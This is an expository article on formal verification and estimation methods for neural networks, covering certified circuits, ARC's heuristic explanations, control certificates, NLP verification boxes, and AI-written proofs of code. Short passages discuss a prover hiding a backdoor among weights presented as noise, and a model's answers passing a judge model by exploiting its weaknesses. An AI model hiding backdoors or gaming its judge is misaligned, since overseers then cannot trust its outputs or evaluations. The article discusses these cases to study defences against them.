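Exact proofs are also possible for a fixed list of prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) certified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, in a modified model the size of GPT-2. One attention head in the circuit is a short symbolic program that selects tokens by their identity and position. In exact arithmetic, the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts. It still does so if every number in its final vector changes by up to 0.01. No finite set of tests could establish this, because there are infinitely many such changes.

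Somani had to build this circuit because the ones he found in the trained model kept failing on new prompts. One circuit for closing brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but wrong on nine of the next 256. The certified circuit isn't the only part of the model that can do the task. The unmodified heads elsewhere in the model still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two attention heads from his original quotation-mark circuit were disabled.

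### A stronger certificate for a block

A universal version of BlockCert would need a replacement simpler than the original and a proven bound on its error over a whole region of inputs. The certificate should include a hash of the original weights and enough evidence for a small checker to confirm the bound.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such bounds for individual layers of GPT-2. The replacements they studied were *transcoders*, which imitate a block's MLP, and *sparse autoencoders*, which reconstruct the vectors that pass between blocks. Like the crosscoders described earlier, both work with features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff took the vectors produced by paraphrases of a sentence, and all blends of those vectors, and used a verifier to bound the replacement's error over that region.

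For the autoencoder at layer 1, they proved that the error is typically below 1 in every coordinate. Paraphrasing changed the model's own vectors by about as much, so this error isn't especially small. The bounds were worse in later layers, and searches for bad inputs found larger errors there too, so the verifier wasn't the only cause. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut its error bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest under paraphrasing. This may be partly due to the model itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

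Ladner and Althoff also propose a way to connect the blocks without multiplying stretch factors. A verifier proves a range for one block's outputs, and the next block's error bound must hold across that whole range. For example, if the outputs always stay between −2 and 2, an error bound that holds for inputs between −3 and 3 is enough, but one that holds only between −1 and 1 is not. So far, the regions where GPT-2's error bounds hold are too small to connect the blocks this way. At layer 6, the region is about a fifth of the size it needs to be.

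## The Alignment Research Center's estimates in place of proofs

Bounds that assume the worst at every step have weakened nearly every attempt to certify a whole network, from the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers to TinyLlama. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that better proofs can solve this problem. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and proposes estimates instead.

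### The argument against proofs

In outline, ARC argues as follows:

1. A proof has to account for every way in which the parts of a network can affect one another.
2. Most of these interactions are incidental to the behaviour in question.
3. To dismiss an incidental interaction, a proof has to show that no hidden pattern makes it matter, and the absence of a pattern is usually out of reach of proof.
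4. The proof therefore falls back on worst-case bounds, which add up until the result is vacuous.

A proof about all inputs must account for every interaction, but it can calculate some of them exactly instead of bounding them. Crude bounds are also enough when a claim has a wide margin. For example, α,β-CROWN could prove claims about limited changes to a picture even for VGGNet16. ARC's argument is therefore much stronger for global properties, such as accuracy over all inputs, than for local ones.

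The leftovers in the small transformer looked like noise and did almost nothing, which is good evidence that many interactions are incidental. But calling an interaction incidental is a judgement made by the person examining it. The overlaps and gaps that loosened the bound for the modular-addition network form a regular pattern, but the researchers had no computationally efficient way to use it.

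ARC supports the claim about missing patterns with examples from mathematics. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. Some statements of this kind do get proved. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC considers the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If "even" and "odd" came up like heads and tails, this share would typically differ from one half by only about 1 in 65,000. Winer notes that mathematicians had already proved that the split is close to even, and that the comparison with coin tosses would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis later that year.

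Unlike the digits of π, a trained network is finite, so a checker can sometimes examine it directly. For example, multiplying out the small transformer's leftover tables showed that they were harmless. This stops working once ReLUs come between the multiplications. A better comparison for those networks is a cryptographic hash function, which is also finite but has no known shortcut.

ARC's argument is about networks as people train them now, so it doesn't rule out training networks so that their properties can be proved. Gross saw no fundamental obstacle to this, and certified training already does it for small image classifiers, though it makes them considerably less accurate. ARC's own plan leaves the network unchanged, but finding the explanation may take as much computing as training did.

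### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which is used to calculate a best guess by assuming that the parts of a system are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection. The guess changes if someone points out another connection.

Take three inputs that are each true half the time, and the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

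Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If we treat the brackets as independent, we estimate that the whole circuit is true 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. Once someone points out that both brackets contain x₂, the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one curve detector feeds another, they assume without proving it that no third unit cancels the signal. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors that the proof bounds. According to ARC, the explanation's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

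### Counting surprise in bits

A proof's quality depends on its length and on how tight its bound is. ARC measures a heuristic explanation with *surprise accounting*, which puts both costs in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. Each lucky fact that the explanation relies on also counts, and a fact that was as likely to be false as true counts as one bit.

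ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
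| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the bits needed for the outputs by almost 150.

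The possible positions for NOT gates form 15 pairs, with one position of each pair in each half. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position per pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both positions do or neither does. If the AND and OR gates were random, this pattern would make the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of −1/8. Both halves would then be FALSE less often, which would raise the chance that the output is TRUE to 78.125%.

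Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. The bottom half is therefore the exact opposite of the top half, as in this smaller version:

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a OR b)

One of the two brackets is always true. The last explanation is also a complete proof, and it is far shorter than checking 256 cases. ARC doesn't expect this in general. For a circuit that computes a hash function, for example, the best explanation may be that the output looks random.

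Under this accounting, the search can stop once the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that went into making the circuit, also measured in bits, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC hopes to find explanations of networks automatically, by adjusting them step by step to reduce the total surprise. The example suggests that this could be difficult. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Noticing only the eight pairs next to the inputs gives a worse total, 115.25 bits, because those eight give no information about the output without the other seven. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck before it reached 23 bits.

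### Doing at least as well as sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more practical target. Random testing estimates average behaviour well, but it fails for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three unrelated conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to produce one catastrophe. Someone who knew this could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. ARC calls this problem *low-probability estimation*. Rare failures matter because they may become common when a model's circumstances change.

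A *mechanistic estimate* is deduced from a network's structure, not inferred from examples of its behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and nothing in its known structure suggests an average output other than 0. We run it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because those 100 results are no reason to revise the guess of 0 for the other inputs. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that some short explanation exists, and the estimate should change only when someone supplies it.

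The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that such estimates can always keep up with sampling. Let M be a network design and θ a set of weights for it. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. For a chatbot, c might be the topic of a conversation and x the rest of the details. The estimator G also receives *advice* a, a string of data about the structure of the weights, and a tolerance ε. The conjecture says that for every design M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is advice a at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε:

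- G takes at most a constant number of times as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- On average over random contexts, G is as accurate as the mean of 1/ε² samples:

E_c[(G(θ, a, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

- G is mechanistic.

Here E is an average over the variable named beside it, and Var is the variance. Without the context, the advice could simply be the answer. The context prevents this because a short string can't list the answers for every context.

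This version is only the claim that good advice exists. In ARC's "train and explain" version, a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the advice as the weights change, using at most a constant multiple of the compute used for training. The accuracy then has to hold on average over the random choices made in training.

The conjecture is bold and unproven. It implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

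### Networks with nothing to explain

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output over random inputs of a feed-forward network with random weights, without running the network.

If a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average ReLU output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, so its input is also close to a bell curve. *Cumulants* describe the curve and how far the true distribution departs from it. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are zero for an exact bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.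 If it tracks them up to order K in a network n units wide, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling, apart from a constant factor. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, and with four, it did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Sampling often still does better in actual running time, because ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) makes no serious attempt to optimise the code.

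The method does best on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit in the last layer exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

The method suits these networks because it assumes they have no structure, which is true by construction, and it requires no advice. In trained networks, the higher cumulants that the method drops can matter a great deal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. ARC's best method based on the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than two sampling methods that favour promising inputs. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to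 train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained. The advice consists of tables of coefficients that describe what the network computes, but ARC hadn't worked out how to sum an infinite series built from them. A year later, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure. He added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

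Deep networks are still difficult to estimate, even when they are untrained. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to find better estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, submissions closed on 17 October.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

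In January 2026, ARC published a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* concentrates on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden units after each:

new h = ReLU(W · h + w · x)

Here h is the list of hidden units, x is the latest number, and W and w are weights. A last table of weights turns the final h into a score for each position.

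| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

When the input is two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand. After the first number, its two units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and after the second they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The score for the first position is y − x and the score for the second is x − y, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

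The trained network is almost the same. Its scores depend on x and y through a different linear formula in each of six regions. In four of these, the formula always picks the right number. In the other two, it compares x with y but weights one of them too heavily, by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network is therefore wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, which happens about once in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000 pairs. Testing gives a similar error rate but would take tens of thousands of samples.

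The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where the formula is safely right, and 22 for the two near-coincidences, each with a probability of 1 in 2¹¹. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, although nobody has measured that amount.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling.

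In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. After 3, 1, 5, they hold about 3 and 2. Others hold the maximum with one earlier number left out, which is the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have too many connections to separate, and ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling.

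ARC set that as a public challenge. Keane took it up in the comments on LessWrong. He sorted the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and found that one unit compares each new number with the running maximum. He also wrote that he did not fully understand the network. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

Gross and colleagues proved that the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers is at least about 95% accurate, though it has about 19 times as many weights as the 432-weight model on which the estimation method failed. The two results are judged by different standards, since random testing would also beat the proved bound. But failing on such a small model is a poor sign for a method meant to work where proofs can't.

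### A correct calculation of the wrong answer

A weak verifier can rerun an estimator on the same weights and advice and confirm that it gets the same number, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because bad advice can push it too high or too low. Rerunning the check would be enough for a certificate with a sound checker, since a badly chosen slope or table of gaps could weaken the bound but couldn't make it false.

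Suppose instead that the three conditions for a catastrophe always occur together, so the true probability is one in a million. If the prover leaves this link out of the advice, both the prover and the verifier get 10⁻¹⁸. Their arithmetic is correct, but the risk is a trillion times larger than their estimate.

The verifier can look for such omissions by sampling. If the estimator predicts 95% accuracy in a randomly chosen context and a few thousand tests give 80%, the advice has left something out. But this works only for common behaviour, and people want these estimates mainly for rare behaviour.

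ARC doesn't think the advice has to be verifiable. In the train-and-explain version, the accuracy guarantee comes from the algorithm that produces the advice during training, so nobody has to check the advice afterwards. This puts part of the prover back into the trusted base, because someone who receives only the finished weights and the advice has to trust that the developer ran the right algorithm on the real training run. A cryptographic proof of training, like those described earlier, could in principle cover this step too, but it would make an already demanding computation even larger.

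ARC also notes that some correct advice can't be checked. Suppose a developer tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high by luck, and no short argument from the weights would show that it is high. An algorithm with access to the search could report this, but the estimator couldn't verify the report. ARC considers a version with verifiable advice, in which the estimator may run longer by a factor equal to the size of θ. For a model with seven billion weights, the estimator could take roughly seven billion times as long, and ARC doesn't expect this version to be feasible.

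The verifier may have to watch the training if the prover is hostile. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless. Hilton gives the simpler example of a backdoor, which may be impossible to detect efficiently from the network's weights.

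One of ARC's ideas is that the advice could be a *compression* of the weights, meaning a shorter program that quickly reproduces them exactly. The checker would run the program, compare the result with the real weights, and treat whatever the program leaves unexplained as random. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network's structure might be hidden behind a calculation that is hard to reverse. The check also can't establish that the compression is complete. A prover could submit a program that explains most of the network but lists the weights of a backdoor one by one, as if they were noise. A rival with a shorter program could expose the omission, but a weak verifier has no general way to tell whether a shorter program exists.

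## Which behaviours can be stated precisely enough to certify

To certify a behaviour, someone must first write it as a formula. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the first nine specifications for the ACAS Xu networks. Nobody has written such a specification for "tells the truth". The table lists eight kinds of behaviour, roughly from easiest to hardest to state. Here f is the network, g is another network or program, Z is a region of inputs and D is a set of inputs.

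| Behaviour | Formula | Where proofs exist |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness near an input x̂ | If ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x and x̂ the same class | Image networks up to VGGNet16 |
| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | Database and video-streaming networks |
| Equivalence | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in Z | Circuits in small image networks |
| Exact answers on a finite task | f(x) = g(x) for every x in D | Small networks written by a language model |
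| Safe control | If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0 and V(next x) ≤ 0 | Tasks with two to six state variables |
| Average accuracy | f(x) is right for at least a share a of D | Small transformers and group networks |
| Probability of a text y after a prompt c | P(y given c) ≤ p | One text and one prompt at a time |
| Honesty, or no intent to harm | None that people agree on | Nowhere |

Robustness has to be local, because a classifier that gave the same class to any two pictures within ε of each other would have to give every picture the same class. We could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps no longer than ε, and the class could never change along the way. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker global version that allows the class to change only for inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

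Monotonicity can hold across all inputs. For example, a database might use a network to predict how many rows a search will return, and widening the search should never lower the prediction. Ladner and colleagues list this requirement among the competition's database and video-streaming claims, all of which α,β-CROWN proved. The specification can be written without knowing the right answer for any search. But it is weak, since a network that predicted 100 rows for every search would satisfy it.

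Whether two networks are equivalent depends on what has to match. Suppose a network scores "cat" at 2.00 and "dog" at 1.99, and a compressed version scores them at 1.99 and 2.00. Every score is within 0.01 of the original, but the answer has changed from "cat" to "dog". Equivalence claims no longer need special tools, because version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once.

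An accuracy claim needs a definition of the right answer. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has one, but the right answer for a photograph is whatever label a person gave it, so a proof about accuracy can cover only labelled photographs.

### A controller and the road it drives on

To prove that a controller is safe, we need a model of what it controls. In the braking example from Komendantskaya, p is the gap between two cars, v is the speed at which it closes, and B is the deceleration that the specification demands. Call p − v²/2B the *margin*. If the car brakes with deceleration a, the gap shrinks at rate v and the closing speed falls at rate a, so the margin changes at the rate

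−v + v·a/B = v(a/B − 1)

This is never negative while the cars are closing and a is at least B, so a positive margin stays positive. The gap is at least as large as the margin, so the cars never touch.

The "safe control" formula in the table generalises this argument. The state x contains everything that matters about the system, here p and v. The rule is h(x) ≤ 0, and V is a function that is at most 0 only in states the controller can keep safe. In the example, V is minus the margin and h is minus the gap. If V(x) ≤ 0 guarantees both that the rule holds now and that V will still be at most 0 a moment later, then the rule holds for ever from any state where V(x) ≤ 0.

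For harder systems, engineers often train a second network to compute V. They call this network a safety certificate, but it proves nothing until a verifier confirms both conditions. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests this verification on nine control tasks. Its developers combine V, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and the verifier must check every state within fixed limits, not just states near chosen examples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every instance and refuted half of them.

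A proof of this kind can fail on the road if its equations leave something out. Komendantskaya's equations assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed. Suppose the gap is 11 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 10 metres before the two speeds match, so the proof applies. But if the car in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the closing speed falls by only 2 metres per second each second, and matching speeds would take 25 metres. The following car crashes in about 1.3 seconds, although its network obeyed the specification throughout.

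The competition's drone benchmark has a further source of error. Its equations of motion are a small network that researchers trained to imitate a drone, so α,β-CROWN's stability proofs apply to that network rather than to a real drone.

### Probabilities and intentions

A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it is, and it starts with "I" with probability 0.9, continues with "am" with probability 0.8 and then "human" with probability 0.01. The probability that its answer begins "I am human" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0072. Running the model and allowing for rounding is enough to prove a bound on this number.

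But the chatbot could claim to be human in many other ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and bounding the total probability of a false claim would require a rule for deciding which of these texts make one. The certificate would also have to cover every way of asking the chatbot whether it is human, which is far more than Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 cover.

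Honesty is harder to specify because it depends on what a model believes as well as what it outputs. Two models might both tell users that a bridge is safe, where one has never received information about the bridge's cracks and the other represents the cracks internally and hides them. If the two always give the same outputs for the same inputs, they satisfy the same input-output specifications, though only the second is lying. A formula for honesty would have to define what a model believes in terms of its activations, and one for harmful intent would have to define what it is trying to achieve.

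Gross suggested a substitute to Filan. A second model, J, judges each answer that the first model, M, gives:

for every prompt x of up to n tokens, J(x, M(x)) = "safe"

This is a precise claim because J is just another network. But Filan pointed out that an answer can look good without being good, and M's answers might pass only because they exploit a weakness in J. Gross thought J wouldn't need to be very trustworthy if the proof were short enough. A short proof would have to identify the main reasons the answers pass, and people could then see whether those reasons had anything to do with safety. Filan said this made him more pessimistic because it showed how much a short proof would accomplish, and Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

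### Which sentences are in the box?

Some legally required behaviours are easy to describe in words. Ladner and colleagues cite EU legislation that requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. One of the competition's sentence classifiers recognises this question. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that the classifier would in theory have to be right every time, although people can ask the question in a nearly infinite number of ways.

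The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which Casadio and three colleagues proposed, turns this requirement into a formula. They started from sentences that ask the question and produced variants of each by changing letters, replacing words and having a language model called Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence. In the specification for each box, lᵢ and uᵢ are the smallest and largest values of zᵢ among the variants' Sentence-BERT vectors:

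if lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1 to 30, then f(z) = "asks about identity"

A second classifier does the same for medical questions. A verifier can settle these claims in seconds, but finding out what they mean for actual sentences is much harder.

Casadio and colleagues warn that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such boxes correspond to valid sentences. In two dimensions, the smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may be unlike either. In 30 dimensions, a box has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion. Nobody can invert Sentence-BERT to list the vectors that do correspond to sentences. This affects α,β-CROWN's refutations too, because each counterexample is a vector that may not come from any sentence.

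The box can also contain sentences that don't belong in it. In an example that Casadio and colleagues discuss, the user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If such a rephrasing gets into the collection, the box includes it by construction, and a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

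A box that sets a range for each of 30 numbers can exclude most new phrasings of a question. If a new phrasing has a 95% chance of falling within each range, and these chances are independent, it lands inside the box only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time.

Casadio and colleagues measured such gaps by generating new sentence variants and counting how many fell inside the regions they had verified. Larger regions contained more of the new variants but were harder to verify. Regions built from variants contained more of the new ones, and were easier to verify, than regions of a fixed size around single sentences. Rotating a box to follow the spread of the variants made it fit them more closely, and training the classifier on the regions meant that more of them could be verified.

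The formula has another weakness. Every box comes from a sentence that does ask about identity, so a classifier that labelled every input "asks about identity", even a question about the weather, would satisfy every specification.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach used for controllers to AI in general. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the braking example, these are the equations of motion, the rule that the cars never touch, and the proof about the margin. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to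 develop the idea. An ARIA grant also supported Komendantskaya's work on proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols in a model, not the physical world. He also argued that for the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

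The phrase "relative to the world model" already means that the proof is about a model. Engineers also rely on models to design bridges and aircraft, and they allow for what they don't know by making cautious assumptions. If the braking model allowed the car in front to brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, the specification would require a gap of more than 25 metres instead of 10, and the crash described above couldn't happen. This caution works when people know roughly what can go wrong. A cautious model of what a new protein might do in the human body would have to allow for almost anything, so a verifier would reject every protein. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for biology and persuasion but much weaker for cars, and weaker still for software, which runs on processors with documented instructions.

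A specification can also rule out a lot of harm without defining it. Gross gave Filan the example of a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". The proof would also show that attackers can't run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print something. The proof has to cover every case, because if the browser printed by itself even very rarely, an attacker might be able to trigger that case on purpose.

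Filan found the 2024 paper somewhat ambiguous about whether the proof should cover the AI itself or what it produces, such as code. Gross favoured proofs about what the AI produces, and would rather prove code correct than large networks.

### Networks written to a specification

If a task has an exact rule, developers can build a network directly from that rule. For *Spec2Weights*, Soumik Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave Claude plain-language descriptions of tasks, and it wrote Python programs that set every weight of a small network without any training. They certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact on every input in a stated set, and a thirteenth, which computes income tax, as accurate to within $1.90. The other two networks perform tasks that have noisy inputs and no exact answer. Each certificate took about a minute or less to compute.

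One network checks card numbers. The rule is to double every other digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, add everything up and accept the number if the total ends in 0. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, far too many to test. But each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the total is always a whole number from 0 to 144. The network's hidden units depend only on this total, so the certificate only has to cover 145 cases, which takes about a tenth of a second.

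These certificates also avoid the rounding problem that weakened many earlier proofs. The 32-bit floating-point format stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, and most of the networks use weights that are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum add up to no more than 2²⁴ times the smallest unit involved, the computer never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. The proof then applies to the network as it runs, provided it isn't switched to 16-bit arithmetic.

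A certificate can also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. On a chain of roads, each of length 5, it should therefore first fail at the 820th road, and it did. It had passed every earlier test on maps with up to 200 places. Tests also missed smaller faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately changed single weights, and 567 of the changes made a network inexact. Testing with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these, while the certificates caught them all.

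In the original set, Claude mistakenly wrote a constant as 4 instead of 5 for the network that calculates the day of the week, which made every date wrong by one day until the researchers corrected the constant. They then generated 30 new specifications and certified 25 of Claude's first attempts as exact. The other five were tax schedules, with errors of up to $0.11. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed the researchers' tests on 23 of the 30, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

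Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers or any tasks that lack an exact rule, so their results don't cover most of what people use neural networks for. They also point out that an ordinary program is simpler when only the rule is needed. A written network is useful mainly where the hardware or a larger model requires one. Certification also doesn't catch errors in the specification, so a network that correctly applies last year's tax rates will pass if the specification contains them.

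### Proofs about the code an AI writes

For most tasks with an exact rule, an AI can write ordinary code and prove properties of that code instead of a neural network. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on compact proofs of neural networks, are co-authors.

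The specifications came from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Developers had already written these tests for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test identifies a way into the library and implies what should happen there, so it can become a specification if "these inputs" is replaced by "every input":

for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

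Claude proved this for 239 such entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are very long. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the average at about 600,000 lines in the proof language Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, whereas Necula and Lee's proofs for packet filters were about three times as long as the code. Gross told Filan in 2025 that proofs about software are usually 10 to 100 times as long as the code, and that their length would matter much less once AI wrote them.

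Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of allotted memory) in the widely used library libexpat. Claude also proved a more demanding claim, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

The trusted base includes a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design less common than x86. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux process that runs an x86 program. Both projects prove claims about machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

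The no-crash specification is narrow. A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it, unless the test also contained assertions about the result. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems described this way still have bugs.

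Proving code correct also helps only where code can do the job. Filan pointed out that aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, presumably because nobody has written a program that does their work as well. Automating their work might require a large network that nobody can prove much about. Gross accepted that some high-stakes settings might need such a network. Other AI systems would then have to understand it well enough to explain why it behaves safely, and he hoped they could turn the explanation into a proof.
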